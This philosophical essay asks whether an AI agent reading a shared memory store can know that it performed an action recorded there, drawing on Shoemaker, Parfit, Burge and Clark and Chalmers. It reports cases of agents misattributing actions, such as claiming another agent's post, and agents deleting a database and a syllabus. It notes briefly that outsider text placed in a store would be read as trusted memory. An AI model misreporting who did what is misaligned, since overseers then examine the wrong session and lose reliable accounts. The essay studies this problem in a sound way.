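# Quasi-memory and shared memory stores: can an AI agent know from memory what it did?

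## Memory, the word "I" and quasi-memory

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending email. Many agents have a memory store, which is text outside the model that an agent can read, and often add to, in later sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context. Suppose that on Wednesday an agent reads this line in its store: "I deleted the old backups on Tuesday." A manager asks what became of the backups, and the agent answers, "I deleted them yesterday." The backups were in fact deleted on Tuesday, but two other sessions write to the same store, and one of them may have deleted them. Can an agent in this position know that it deleted the backups itself?

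A person who remembers deleting a file may be wrong about the day or the file, but does not normally wonder whether somebody else deleted it. Philosophers have argued for decades over what gives memory this feature and whether memory could lose it. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the idea of quasi-memory in 1970 as part of that debate. Quasi-memory is a kind of access to the past that works like memory, except that the past may be another person's. Shoemaker meant it as a thought experiment about human beings, and most of those who took it up also had human beings in mind, so any application to AI agents is an inference from their work.

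### Immunity to error through misidentification

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, compared two reports that a person might make from memory, "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached" and "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The report about John can be false even if the speaker remembers the incident perfectly, because the man who shouted may have been someone else who looked and sounded just like John. The speaker may have mistaken him for John at the time, or later, when going by the remembered face and voice. Shoemaker held that the report about oneself cannot be wrong in this way. Speakers can misremember the incident, but they cannot remember it fully and accurately and be wrong only in thinking that they were the one who shouted.

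Philosophers call this feature immunity to error through misidentification. A judgment "I was F", where F is any act, experience or property, has this immunity when one cannot know, on the same basis, that someone was F and be wrong only in thinking it was oneself. In *Remember me?*, Salje (2024) uses almost the same definition for judgments from memory.

Immunity is much weaker than infallibility. Coliva (2006), in *Error through misidentification*, gives the example of a person who remembers being in a remote part of Scotland five years ago. The memory may be false, and the person may never have been there. But that is a different mistake from seeing a woman in a red hat and wrongly taking her for your Aunt Miriam.

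Immunity also depends on how one came to make the judgment, as Shoemaker's own counterexample shows. Someone says "I blushed when Jones made that remark" because she remembers seeing a blushing face in a mirror and taking it for her own. If the face was her twin's, her memory of the mirror is accurate and complete, and her claim is false only because she has the wrong person. Had she felt the heat in her own cheeks, she would have had no reflection to mistake for herself. Shoemaker drew from such cases the general rule that memory preserves whatever protection the judgment had at the time of the event. If she could have been wrong then about who was blushing, she can be wrong in the same way when she recalls it.

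Relying on words from an outside source carries the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self consciousness* entry describes a patient named Smith who overhears an analyst remark that Smith is jealous of someone. He concludes that he is jealous, but the analyst meant another Smith. If he had noticed the jealousy by introspection, the same conclusion would have been immune to this error. Salje draws a similar contrast between remembering an event and reading one's own name in a newspaper account of it. These examples resemble the agent and its store more closely than the shouting example does, because the agent also gets its information by reading.

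Shoemaker counted a mistake as misidentification only if the person has a particular other person in mind and confuses that person with himself. If Jones says "You are a fool" and a bystander wrongly thinks the remark was for him, the bystander knows that Jones insulted someone but has no particular victim in mind, so Shoemaker did not count this as misidentification. The philosopher James Pryor later argued for a wider notion. *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (Coliva and Palmira, 2024) describes his example of a man who smells skunk in his garden, sees several animals there and settles on the wrong one. The man knew that something in the garden was a skunk but was wrong about which animal it was. The definition given earlier covers both kinds of case, and stored records need the wider notion because an agent can learn from an unsigned note that some session deleted the backups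 without having any particular session in mind to confuse with itself.

### Three errors about who did what

The line about the backups could lead the agent astray in three ways, and immunity bears on only one of them.

A session may have planned the deletion, recorded it as done and stopped before running the command. An agent that repeats the line is then wrong about what happened, but it has not mistaken anyone else for itself, because nobody deleted anything.

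Alternatively, another session deleted the backups, and the agent mistakes the act for its own. The record is right about the event, so the agent knows from it that someone deleted the backups and is wrong only about who did it. Immunity to error through misidentification would rule out this mistake.

The agent might instead delete the backups itself and later report that the manager did. Like the false report about John, this is a mistake about identity in a claim about someone else. Shoemaker's immunity doesn't rule it out, because that immunity covers only claims that one makes about oneself with "I".

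Agents with memory have been found to credit their own contributions to someone else. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept track of what a user had agreed to. An agent shows false common ground when it treats an unaccepted proposal as settled. When the agents ran on a Qwen model, turning memory on raised the rate of this error by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. An agent could retrieve its own suggestion from memory in a form that looked like an instruction from the user.

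The most controlled evidence of the opposite mistake, taking another's contribution as one's own, comes from Xu's *Mine or Yours?* (2026). Xu gave two copies of one language model a private card each. Each card set a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability, and only one mentioned a surcharge on Thursday packages. Xu then let the copy whose card didn't mention the surcharge read its partner's key-value cache, the internal data a model stores for text it has already processed. This copy gave the surcharge correctly in every answer, so the partner's information had arrived. But when asked which priority it had started with, it named the partner's in 49.3% of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without access to the cache, it never named the partner's priority. Choosing between the two priorities without regard to whose they were would also produce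 the partner's about half the time.

A memory store holds text, however, and the error was much rarer with text. When the partner's reflection on its choice came in a message signed with the partner's name, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own. When the message was unsigned, Qwen made the mistake in 14.6% of its answers and Llama in none. These results are more relevant to stored notes, and they give some reason to believe that a name on the note helps. But they come from two small models and concern an assigned priority, which is not quite the same as a past act.

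Other signs of the mistake are weaker. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to misleading advice from users, found that agents used first-person wording such as "I think" for an idea more than twice as often when the user had given bad advice. A language model did the counting. An agent that has accepted a suggestion can fairly write "I think", so the wording does not show that it has lost track of where the idea came from.

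*My Memory Lies to Me (And Yours Might Too)*, a blog post signed by an agent called sami openlife, describes an incident that fits this pattern almost too well. According to the post, the agent told its user that it had written a popular post on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent had written it, and sami openlife had only commented on it, four times. On the same day, sami openlife emailed one person three times because in each new session it had no record of having replied. This second error is forgetting and involves no confusion about who acted. The account is pseudonymous and nobody has checked it, so it can only serve as an illustration.

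Mistakes about who did something matter because people act on what agents report about themselves. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported on a coding agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds and then apologized. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent that had also erased a year of lecture notes wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Such an apology makes sense only from whoever did the damage. Similarly, Shoemaker held that people can properly feel remorse, and one central kind of pride, only about acts they did themselves. Whether or not an agent can feel remorse, people use its "I did it" to decide what to do next. A manager who wants to correct the fault, or to find out what else went wrong in that run, will start with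 the session that admitted to it, and if that is the wrong session, the one that caused the damage goes unexamined.

### What memory requires, and quasi-memory

Shoemaker's explanation of why memory protects the word "I" starts from the previous awareness condition, which requires that whoever remembers an event was aware of it when it happened. People today can remember the fact that Caesar invaded Britain, but they can't remember the invasion itself. Shoemaker noted that he could be said to remember Kennedy's assassination, but hardly to remember Kennedy being shot, since what he remembered was hearing the news. For memory of events, which was his subject, the condition requires the person remembering to be someone who was there.

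A person can remember being present at an act without having done it. Shoemaker distinguished recalling an act from the inside, as the person who did it, from recalling it from the outside, as an onlooker. Remembering firing a gun, for example, differs from remembering the sight of someone else firing it. As long as the previous awareness condition holds, an act that one remembers from the inside is one's own, whereas an act remembered from the outside may be anyone's. The woman in the mirror case could be wrong that the blush was hers because she recalls it as an onlooker would.

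People do not always remember an event from the point of view they had at the time. Psychologists call recall from a different point of view observer memory. *Episodic memory is not immune to error through misidentification* uses research on observer memory to argue against the philosopher Jordi Fernández, who had claimed that this research is compatible with immunity. An agent faces a different difficulty. A note that begins "I deleted" is worded like a memory from the inside, but the wording stays the same whoever reads it.

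Shoemaker arrived at quasi-memory by loosening the previous awareness condition. Quasi-memory is memory-like knowledge of a past event. Someone must have been aware of the event at the time, but that person need not be the one who now recalls it. Ordinary memory is the special case in which they are the same person.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit adopted the idea and shortened the name to q-memory. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) set three requirements: a person has a belief about a past experience that seems like a memory, someone really had that experience, and the belief depends on the experience in the same kind of way that a memory does. He thought that people who knew they could q-remember other people's experiences would stop finding "I did that" in their memories. They would instead find the more guarded "Someone—probably I—did that", and might then have to work out who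 it was. The agent with the missing backups could put its answer the same way.

Salje imagines surgeons removing the parts of Earl's brain that encode his experience of looking up at the windows of the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona, and grafting them onto Larry's. Larry has never been to Barcelona. He wakes with an impression of sunlight streaming through high windows and judges, "I was in the Sagrada Familia." He seems to know that someone was there and to be wrong only about who it was, though Salje goes on to deny that this is his mistake.

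On Shoemaker's account, knowledge that is just like memory cannot be inferred from diaries, photographs or other present evidence. A memory store looks a lot like a diary, so it is an open question whether an agent that reads one has quasi-memory or has only consulted a document.

Cases like Larry's led Shoemaker to distinguish two strengths of immunity. A judgment has de facto immunity if misidentification does not actually occur but could if the world were different. It has logical immunity if the nature of the judgment rules out misidentification however the world is arranged. Shoemaker concluded that memory gives only de facto immunity, while the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that it gives logical immunity. According to Coliva and Palmira, there is now wide agreement that claims about oneself from memory are immune, though perhaps only de facto.

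The difference has little practical importance for human beings, since no surgeon can do to Larry what Salje imagines. It matters more for agents, because engineers decide which sessions can write to a store and which can read it, and they can open one store to many sessions at once. If an agent's "I did this" has only de facto immunity, an ordinary decision about software could remove that immunity.

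## How one agent's records reach another agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. On Monday one session of the agent, session B, refunds order 4417 and adds the line "I refunded order 4417" to the memory store. On Tuesday the customer writes again and reaches session A, which runs the same model with the same settings. Session A reads the line and tells the customer, "I refunded your order." Session A is right that the order was refunded, but it has never issued a refund itself.

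The shop is imaginary, but companies already offer every part of this arrangement. Session A can receive records of another session's past through a store that many sessions share, a working file that several agents use during a task, or a process that merges the records of many sessions. The line gets from session B to session A in the same way whether or not the word "I" can cover both.

### What an agent has to go on

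A language model works only from what it learned in training and from its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens, or small pieces of text, that go into a model when it generates output.

That context normally contains nothing from earlier sessions. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies, each session starts with a fresh context by default, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Whatever the agent built up during a session is gone when the session ends. When session A opens on Tuesday, its context contains nothing about Monday's refund.

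Nothing carries over unless the software around the model saves text somewhere else and puts it into a later context. Some systems load the text at the start. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, opens each conversation with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, of an index of notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. Longer notes stay on disk, and the agent has to open them itself when it needs them. Other systems search a large collection and add the passages that best match the task. *Agent memory*, an overview by the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that such a search can return something related to the question that lacks the exact information.

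Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets Claude ask to view, create, edit or delete files in a directory, while the developer's application carries out the requests. In its example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. Claude asks to see the directory, and the application returns a list of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude asks for the guidelines, and the application returns the text with numbered lines. Claude then has that text in its context as it helps with the ticket.

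The application returns the memory file as the result of a tool call, just as it would return a web page or a program's output. The model reads it like any other text, with no special channel for memories. The developer can even change the wording of the result, since Claude reads whatever the application sends.

When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds instructions to the system prompt (the text a model receives before the user's first message) for Claude to view "your memory directory" before doing anything else and check it for "earlier progress". An agent that then finds "I refunded order 4417" has been told, in effect, that this is its own earlier work. But the developer's application can serve the same directory to any number of conversations without the instructions changing.

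If each session counts as a separate agent, a session starts with another agent's notes even without such sharing. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and that every later session read the log before starting and update it before ending. When a new session opens the log, it has written none of the entries. When sessions run one after another, it is natural to treat them as one agent that keeps a diary. That is harder when many sessions run at once and write to the same store.

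### A store that many sessions share

In Managed Agents, a developer creates a memory store, which is a collection of text documents, and attaches it to a session when the session begins. The store appears as a folder in the session's sandbox, the closed-off computing environment where the agent works. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for other files. Anthropic automatically adds a note to the system prompt with the folder's name and location, the developer's description of it, and whether the agent may write there.

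A session can write to the store unless the developer makes the store read-only. Anthropic keeps the folder in sync across all the sessions that share the store, so session B's line about the refund could appear in session A's folder while session A is in the middle of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the post that launched the feature, several agents can work on one store at the same time without overwriting one another.

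A store can hold up to 10,000 documents, and a session can have up to eight stores. Anthropic advises developers to use several small stores with a clear purpose, such as one for each user, team or project. This limits how widely a record is shared, but it would not separate the shop's sessions A and B. They serve the same customer, so they would share a store even if the shop kept one for each customer.

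People as well as sessions can write to a store. A developer can fill it before any agent runs, and can later edit any document in it directly. An employee at the shop might have typed "I refunded order 4417" after handling the refund by hand. Text from outsiders can also end up there, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that later sessions would then read it as trusted memory.

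Claude Code sessions can share notes without anyone deciding to attach a store. Programmers often keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees, so they can work on different changes at the same time. Claude Code keeps a single notes directory for all of a project's worktrees, so sessions in different worktrees read and add to the same notes. Anthropic nevertheless describes these as notes that Claude saves for itself.

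Many of these notes record something other than past actions. Claude Code saves the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches that the user has confirmed, decisions about ongoing work, and places to look for information. If session B notes that a customer prefers email, session A can use that fact, whoever learned it. The trouble arises with entries that report what someone did, which make up most of a progress log.

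### Working files that several agents use

Agents that share a text don't have to run the same model. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, lets developers attach one block of text to several agents. When one agent changes the block, the others see the change immediately. Letta's *Shared memory* suggests uses including a task list where a supervising agent writes assignments and worker agents update the status, and a handoff note that one agent writes for the next.

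The contents of such a block depend on how other agents edited it. Several agents can safely add text at once. An agent can also replace a particular passage, but the edit fails if another agent has changed that passage in the meantime. If two agents each rewrite the whole block, the version finished last replaces the other. A first-person line in a shared block may therefore be left over from an earlier agent, or it may come from an agent that rewrote everything around it.

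Letta also offers shared repositories, which its *Shared memory* describes as folders under Git, a version control system used to track changes. An agent edits its own copy of the files and sends its changes to a central copy, from which the other agents can fetch them. Each agent also has a separate memory for its identity, skills and long-term memories. An agent therefore has a clue that session A lacks about who wrote a line, namely where the line is stored, because a line in the shared folder could be anybody's.

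In Anthropic's service, a lead agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agents share a sandbox and files, but each keeps its own conversation history. They can run different models: in one of Anthropic's examples, an engineering lead runs on Claude Opus 5.5, while a code reviewer and a test writer run on Claude Haiku 5.5. Any agent can open a file that another has written, but the file doesn't come with the conversation in which the other agent decided what to write.

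This allows a variant of the refund case. Session B now runs a different model from session A, and the two handle the customer's complaint together using a shared scratchpad, a working file that several agents read and write during one task. Session B issues the refund and writes "I refunded order 4417" in the scratchpad. Session A reads the line and tells the customer, "I refunded your order." The two sessions share only the scratchpad and the task, so one cannot defend session A by pointing out that the same model issued the refund, as one could in the original case.

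Agents may not know that they are sharing a file. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Each entry had a name, but nothing marked which agent had written it.

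In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two of the agents each had to find the eighth term of a different number sequence. The first agent worked out 52 and saved it under the name "eighth_term". Five seconds later, the second agent saved its own answer, 77, under the same name, overwriting the 52. When the first agent looked up the entry, it got 77. It noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. Its note gives no sign that it suspected the 77 came from another writer.

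Abrahamsson and colleagues found that agents read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs in which one became visible. This doesn't show that the agents mistook those entries for their own, since an agent can use a number without determining where it came from.

The instructions strongly affected whether agents looked at the store again after others had written to it. With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs when the prompt included "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that clause, this happened in 1 of 50 runs. A second team member independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same two results. Anthropic's memory tool comes with a stronger instruction for the agent to look in its memory before doing anything else.

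The first agent in the arithmetic example could have caught the error because its context still contained its own earlier steps, including the one in which it saved 52. Session A could make a similar check in the scratchpad variant, since any refund command it had issued during the task would appear in its context. But in the original case, Monday's events would be missing from session A's context whoever had issued the refund, so session A can't infer from their absence whether it issued the refund itself.

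This check is less reliable in long tasks. When a conversation grows too long, many systems replace the older part with a summary, and the model may lose access to details the summary omits, as AAIF notes. So an agent can't be sure it never made a refund just because the summarised conversation doesn't mention one.

### Records that merge several sessions

A store that many sessions write to tends to fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, because each session adds notes as it works. Anthropic offers a process called dreaming to clean up the store. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the process, which Anthropic still labels a research preview.

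A developer starts a dream by choosing one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the software first copies the store. A Claude model then reads the stored entries and the session transcripts and reorganises the copy. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest information, and adds new insights. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The original store doesn't change, and the developer can review the reorganised copy, then attach it to future sessions or discard it.

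Dreaming is meant to carry lessons from one agent to another. Anthropic describes it as finding patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have arrived at, and a team's shared preferences. Developers can let it update memory automatically instead of reviewing the changes.

A consolidated entry is a memory that a model writes as new text by merging or summarising the records of several sessions. That model need not have taken part in any of the events. An entry in the first person would be especially confusing, since the "I" would not refer to the session that wrote it.

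In a second variant of the refund case, session A first checks the customer's order and notes, "I checked the order." Session B then makes the refund and records it as before. A consolidation process merges the two entries about the order into one: "I checked the order and refunded it." Session A later reads the merged entry and tells the customer that it did both.

The entry correctly records that someone checked the order and someone refunded it, but no single session did both. Session A is right that it checked the order and wrong that it refunded it. If its check is still in its context, the first half of the entry will match what it did, which could make the second half look more trustworthy than "I refunded order 4417" would on its own.

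This variant illustrates a risk rather than a known fault, because Anthropic describes merging duplicates but gives no example in which two sessions' actions end up in one first-person sentence. The variant's timing also differs from that of Anthropic's system, where a developer can attach a store only when creating a session, so a new session would normally be the first to read the result of a dream. Other products, such as LangMem, would fit the variant better. According to AAIF, LangMem can consolidate memories while conversations continue.

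### Who can see which session wrote an entry

Every change to a document in one of Anthropic's memory stores creates a version, which records the change and who made it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, this record contains the session's ID if an agent made the change, and the user's ID if a person made it through Anthropic's website. If outside software made the change, the record identifies the key or account the software used.

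Developers can also consult a session's log, which contains every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that this is enough to reconstruct a whole run. The shop's developer could therefore learn from the version record that session B wrote the line, and from session B's log that session B issued the refund.

Session A doesn't get this information when it reads the line, because the agent just opens a file, and the version records are in the interface that developers' programs use. Even the entry that a developer's program retrieves has no author field. Anthropic lists fields for the entry's ID, location, text, size, digital fingerprint, creation time and time of last change, and for the IDs of its store and current version. To learn who made the change, the program has to look up that version separately. A developer could build a tool that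 does this for the agent, but ordinary file reading doesn't. Unless session B put its own ID in the text, session A sees only "I refunded order 4417".

When Claude writes a note that begins with a standard header, Claude Code adds the time of writing to the header. Anthropic says this shows both the user and Claude how current the information is. It mentions no similar label for the session that wrote the note, so a later session can tell from the header how old the note is, but not which session wrote it.

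Letta's shared repositories come closest to showing the agent who wrote what. Agents that run on Letta's servers can inspect a repository's history, and Git records an author for every set of changes. The history would help only if an agent thought to check it and the agents didn't all save their changes under the same name. In shared blocks, an agent can see who wrote what only if someone includes that in the text. Letta advises developers to include timestamps and agent IDs, though its reason is to stop agents from interfering with one another's edits.

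Consolidation makes it hard even for the developer to find the author. A dream runs in its own session, so the version record for "I checked the order and refunded it" would presumably name that session, not A or B. The developer would have to check the original store or the transcripts to learn who made the refund. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, although it keeps recent versions of any document still in a store.

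## The view that stored records are testimony, not memory

A tenant who finds an unsigned diary in a shared house can learn from it what one of the tenants did, but she has to establish that the diary is hers before she can say "I did that". Session A seems to be in the same position when it reads "I refunded order 4417" in the store.

On this view, session A has accepted testimony about the refund rather than remembering or misremembering it. Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn from the words of others. The session's claim "I refunded your order" never had immunity to error through misidentification, so the shop didn't remove that immunity by letting several sessions write to one store. The arguments for this view come from work on human beings.

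### Inference from a diary

When Shoemaker excluded diaries from quasi-memory, he meant to exclude knowledge that people infer from present data using empirical generalizations. A geologist who sees a layer of ash and concludes that a volcano erupted relies on a generalization about where ash comes from. A reader of diaries relies on one about diarists, perhaps that they mostly write down what happened. Session A would need the generalization that sessions usually record only refunds they have made.

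In other respects the store fits Shoemaker's description rather well. He required the quasi-rememberer's present state to correspond to the past state of someone who was aware of the event, and a stronger version of his account also requires the earlier state to cause the later one. If session B was aware of making the refund, that awareness led to the note, and the note led to session A's belief. Session A still doesn't qualify, because it reached that belief by inference.

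A lack of conscious reasoning is poor evidence that a belief is direct in any interesting sense, as Christensen and Kornblith (1997) argue in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*. Their character Ben looks at a clock and believes that it is three o'clock, without consciously reasoning about numerals or the reliability of clocks. If someone asked him why he believed it, he might well mention the clock. This example is a reason to distrust a defender of the store who answers that session A infers nothing and simply reads the line and replies to the customer. If someone asked session A why it believed what the line says, it could mention only the note.

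Still, philosophers disagree about what counts as inference, and the testimony view would be fragile if it depended on that alone.

### Being told again

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the causal theory of memory in their 1966 paper "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009) set out the theory's three conditions in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. To remember a public event, such as a car accident, a person must now represent it with reasonable accuracy and must have observed it at the time. The experience must also have produced a state in the person, or a series of states, that helps produce the present representation. Martin and Deutscher called what the experience leaves behind a memory trace.

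Martin and Deutscher tested the third condition with the case of Kent, who has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident erases Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells Kent the story, and Kent can describe the first accident again. His description is accurate, he was there, and his own experience started the causal chain that led to it. But Martin and Deutscher denied that he remembers the first accident, because everything he can now say about it comes from Gray.

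Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, call this relearning and contrast it with prompting. A person may need a lot of help from others and still remember, provided a trace from the original experience also contributes.

Session A fails the second condition in the refund case because it never observed the refund. Quasi-memory was designed not to require that condition, so a fairer test is a session that did make the refund. Suppose session A refunds the order at nine, writes the note itself and keeps working. The software later replaces the older part of its conversation with a summary that omits the refund. At noon, session A finds its note in the store and tells the customer, "I refunded your order." The claim is true, but session A, like Kent, has only relearned what it did. If the refund command were still in its context, the note might have prompted it to remember.

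A store outside the model could still be memory. Martin and Deutscher rejected the rule that the causal chain must stay inside the rememberer's body. They described a student who can't remember chemical formulae, so he inscribes them on his palm with a hot needle. During the examination he feels the marks and writes the formulae down. The chain never leaves his body, yet he doesn't remember what he read in the book. They also imagined creatures that receive factory-made metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing when separated from them. These creatures do remember, even though their memory traces may be in the boxes.

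As Sutton and Windhorst read the example, the creatures remember by means of the box, as people do by means of their brains, rather than inspecting it and then forming a view about the past. An agent that lists a directory, opens a file and reads a sentence is more like the student with his palm.

One sign of remembering is that more comes back than the prompt supplied. Kent would be remembering if Gray's story brought back the smell of the car, which Gray had never mentioned. Similarly, one could ask session A what the customer had complained about, if the note left that out. But this test is weak even for people. Sutton and Windhorst point out that Kent might come to believe Gray's story and then fill it in with plausible details from general knowledge. Language models also produce plausible details easily, so the shop would have to check the answer against session B's log.

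Michaelian and Robins report that psychologists increasingly treat remembering as construction, and that some philosophers have abandoned the causal theory's requirement of a trace. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers the car as blue. After hearing that it was green, she remembers it as green. Testimony has made her memory more accurate, so the line between remembering and being told is less sharp than Kent's case suggests. But the witness did see the crash and took only the colour from someone else, whereas session A took the whole event from the note.

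### Taking someone's word for it

The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguished memory that merely preserves a thought from accepting another person's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that purely preservative memory preserves a thought along with its warrant, whatever entitles the thinker to believe it. For example, someone working on the tenth line of a proof can rely on the third line without proving it again.

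People who accept what others tell them need a new warrant. Burge held that they normally have one, because speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. He did not regard this acceptance as an inference. On his account, session A could believe the note without reasoning about whether notes are reliable, and still be taking another's word. This answers the objection that session A infers nothing.

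Burge originally thought that a warrant of this kind could be independent of perception, but Christensen and Kornblith disagreed. If Ben learns that he hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign, he loses his reason to believe in the sign. But someone who hallucinated the diagram that helped her grasp a proof of Pythagoras's theorem still has the proof. Burge later accepted, for reasons of his own, that hearing or reading the words makes the warrant at least slightly empirical. Session A likewise depends on the text in front of it. If the shop's software had returned a file from another shop by mistake, session A would have no reason to believe that anyone had refunded the order.

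Even a record in one's own hand can be testimony. Barnett (2015) argues in *Is memory merely testimony from one's former self?* that memory and a diary play different psychological roles, and that this changes what can justify a belief. In his example, a detective concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without recalling the clues. According to Barnett, the detective's belief is still only as well justified as the clues made it, while the chief's depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds his conclusion in a long-lost diary. He now needs a reason to trust the diary, just as the chief needed a reason to trust him.

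Burge supports the testimony view less clearly than this suggests. Barnett notes that an analogy between memory and testimony runs through Burge's work, and *Is Memory Preservation?* describes him as treating both as ways of passing on something that someone has already verified. For the refund case, memory and testimony differ most clearly in what happens to the word "I".

Burge argued that preserved thoughts carry a marker that ties them to the thinker. Intentions need such a marker because my intention isn't fulfilled if someone else does what I intended to do. If session A planned to refund the order and then read that another session had done so, it would have nothing left to do, but it would not have carried out its plan. Reasoning also needs the marker, because the reasoner must find a new warrant for an earlier step unless memory marks that step as the reasoner's own.

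This suggests that the context preserves an agent's own thoughts, while the store supplies testimony from others. That division may be too simple, because an agent's earlier steps in a session also reach the model as text. If reading text always amounts to accepting testimony, an agent has hardly any memory at all. A defender of the testimony view therefore needs something beyond the text to mark those steps as the agent's own, and experiments are needed to find out whether models have anything of the kind.

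### Whose "I" is in the note

If Mary tells Ben "I am hungry", Ben learns that Mary is hungry. He has to replace her "I" with "Mary" or "she", and people do this so easily that they don't notice it.

The "I" in a note normally refers to whoever wrote the note, so session A can learn from the line that its writer refunded order 4417. To conclude "I refunded order 4417", session A also needs the premise "I wrote this line", which is an identification. That premise is false because session B wrote the line, although the record of the refund is accurate. Session A knows that someone refunded the order and is wrong only in thinking that it was session A, which is misidentification at least in Pryor's wider sense. If session A had written the line, its conclusion would have been true but would have rested on the same premise.

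People who read their own diaries routinely make the same identification, and Shoemaker's discussion of place names helps explain why they can. A man who remembers an explosion in front of a certain building may be wrong because he saw an identical building instead. He doesn't worry that he has confused New York with a duplicate, because there is no duplicate anywhere he could have been. Similarly, a diarist who lives alone can assume that she is the "I" in the diary. Session A can't assume this, because other sessions of the same model write to the same store.

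"I" does not always refer to the writer. A secretary who drafts a letter for her employer to sign writes "I" and means the employer. The model that wrote the merged entry "I checked the order and refunded it" did neither, so the entry is false if "I" refers to the writer. If "I" keeps its meaning from the original notes, it refers to session A for the check and session B for the refund. On either reading, session A can't truthfully repeat the sentence.

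Using a name instead of "I" would not remove the identification. Shoemaker observed that speakers can refer to themselves by name, as when De Gaulle announces what De Gaulle intends. Session B could likewise write "Session B refunded order 4417". Session A would still have to know whether it was session B, but it would be less likely to overlook the question.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) contains the best-known argument for treating a written record as part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on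 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays.

They considered the objection that Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga has more direct access to her memory. They replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because if Otto and his notebook form a single cognitive system, information that passes between them stays within that system. Reading may feel different from recalling, but they saw no reason why that should determine whether Otto has a belief.

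The argument may seem even stronger for an agent. Otto still has some of his memory, but session A can access Monday's events only through the store, so only the store could play the role of memory between sessions. With Anthropic's memory tool, the session is also instructed to check the store before doing anything else.

Clark and Chalmers did not extend the claim to every record that someone might consult. They listed four features of Otto's case:

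- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant.
- The information is available to him without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

How well an agent's store matches the first three depends on the software and the task. The agents in the arithmetic experiment rarely went back to their store unless prompted, and one rejected what it found there. An agent with firm instructions and no conflicting information would be closer to Otto.

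Session B's note lacks the fourth feature, since session A never endorsed the line before reading it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires this feature. They noted that it may make having a belief depend partly on a person's history, and that one could drop it for that reason. But it is the only one of the four that depends on who put the information there. Without it, session B's notes can be session A's beliefs as soon as the store is attached.

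Even then, the argument concerns belief, and Otto's belief about the museum contains no "I". Sutton and Windhorst give the example of a man who can truly say he remembers that a bee stung him when he was 18 months old, because his family has told him so. He has believed it for years, but he doesn't remember being stung. If his family had confused him with his brother, he would be wrong about whom the bee stung. A record can therefore be a standing belief and still be open to error about whose past it describes.

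Sutton and Windhorst also argue that supporters of the extended mind should agree with Martin and Deutscher about Kent, because Gray's knowledge of the accident doesn't drive Kent's thinking in the way the boxes drive the creatures' remembering. By their account, Clark thinks a notebook can be a means of remembering if its owner uses it automatically, without first consulting it and then interpreting what it contains.

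### Two people with one notebook

Suppose Otto shares his notebook with Nora, who has the same illness and relies on it just as much. The entry about the museum serves them both equally well. Then Otto writes "I took my tablets at eight." At nine Nora opens the notebook and trusts the entry as she trusts every other, so she doesn't take her own tablets.

Both of them have access to the entry, trust it and act on it, but its "I" refers to only one of them. So how they use the entry can't determine whose tablets it is about.

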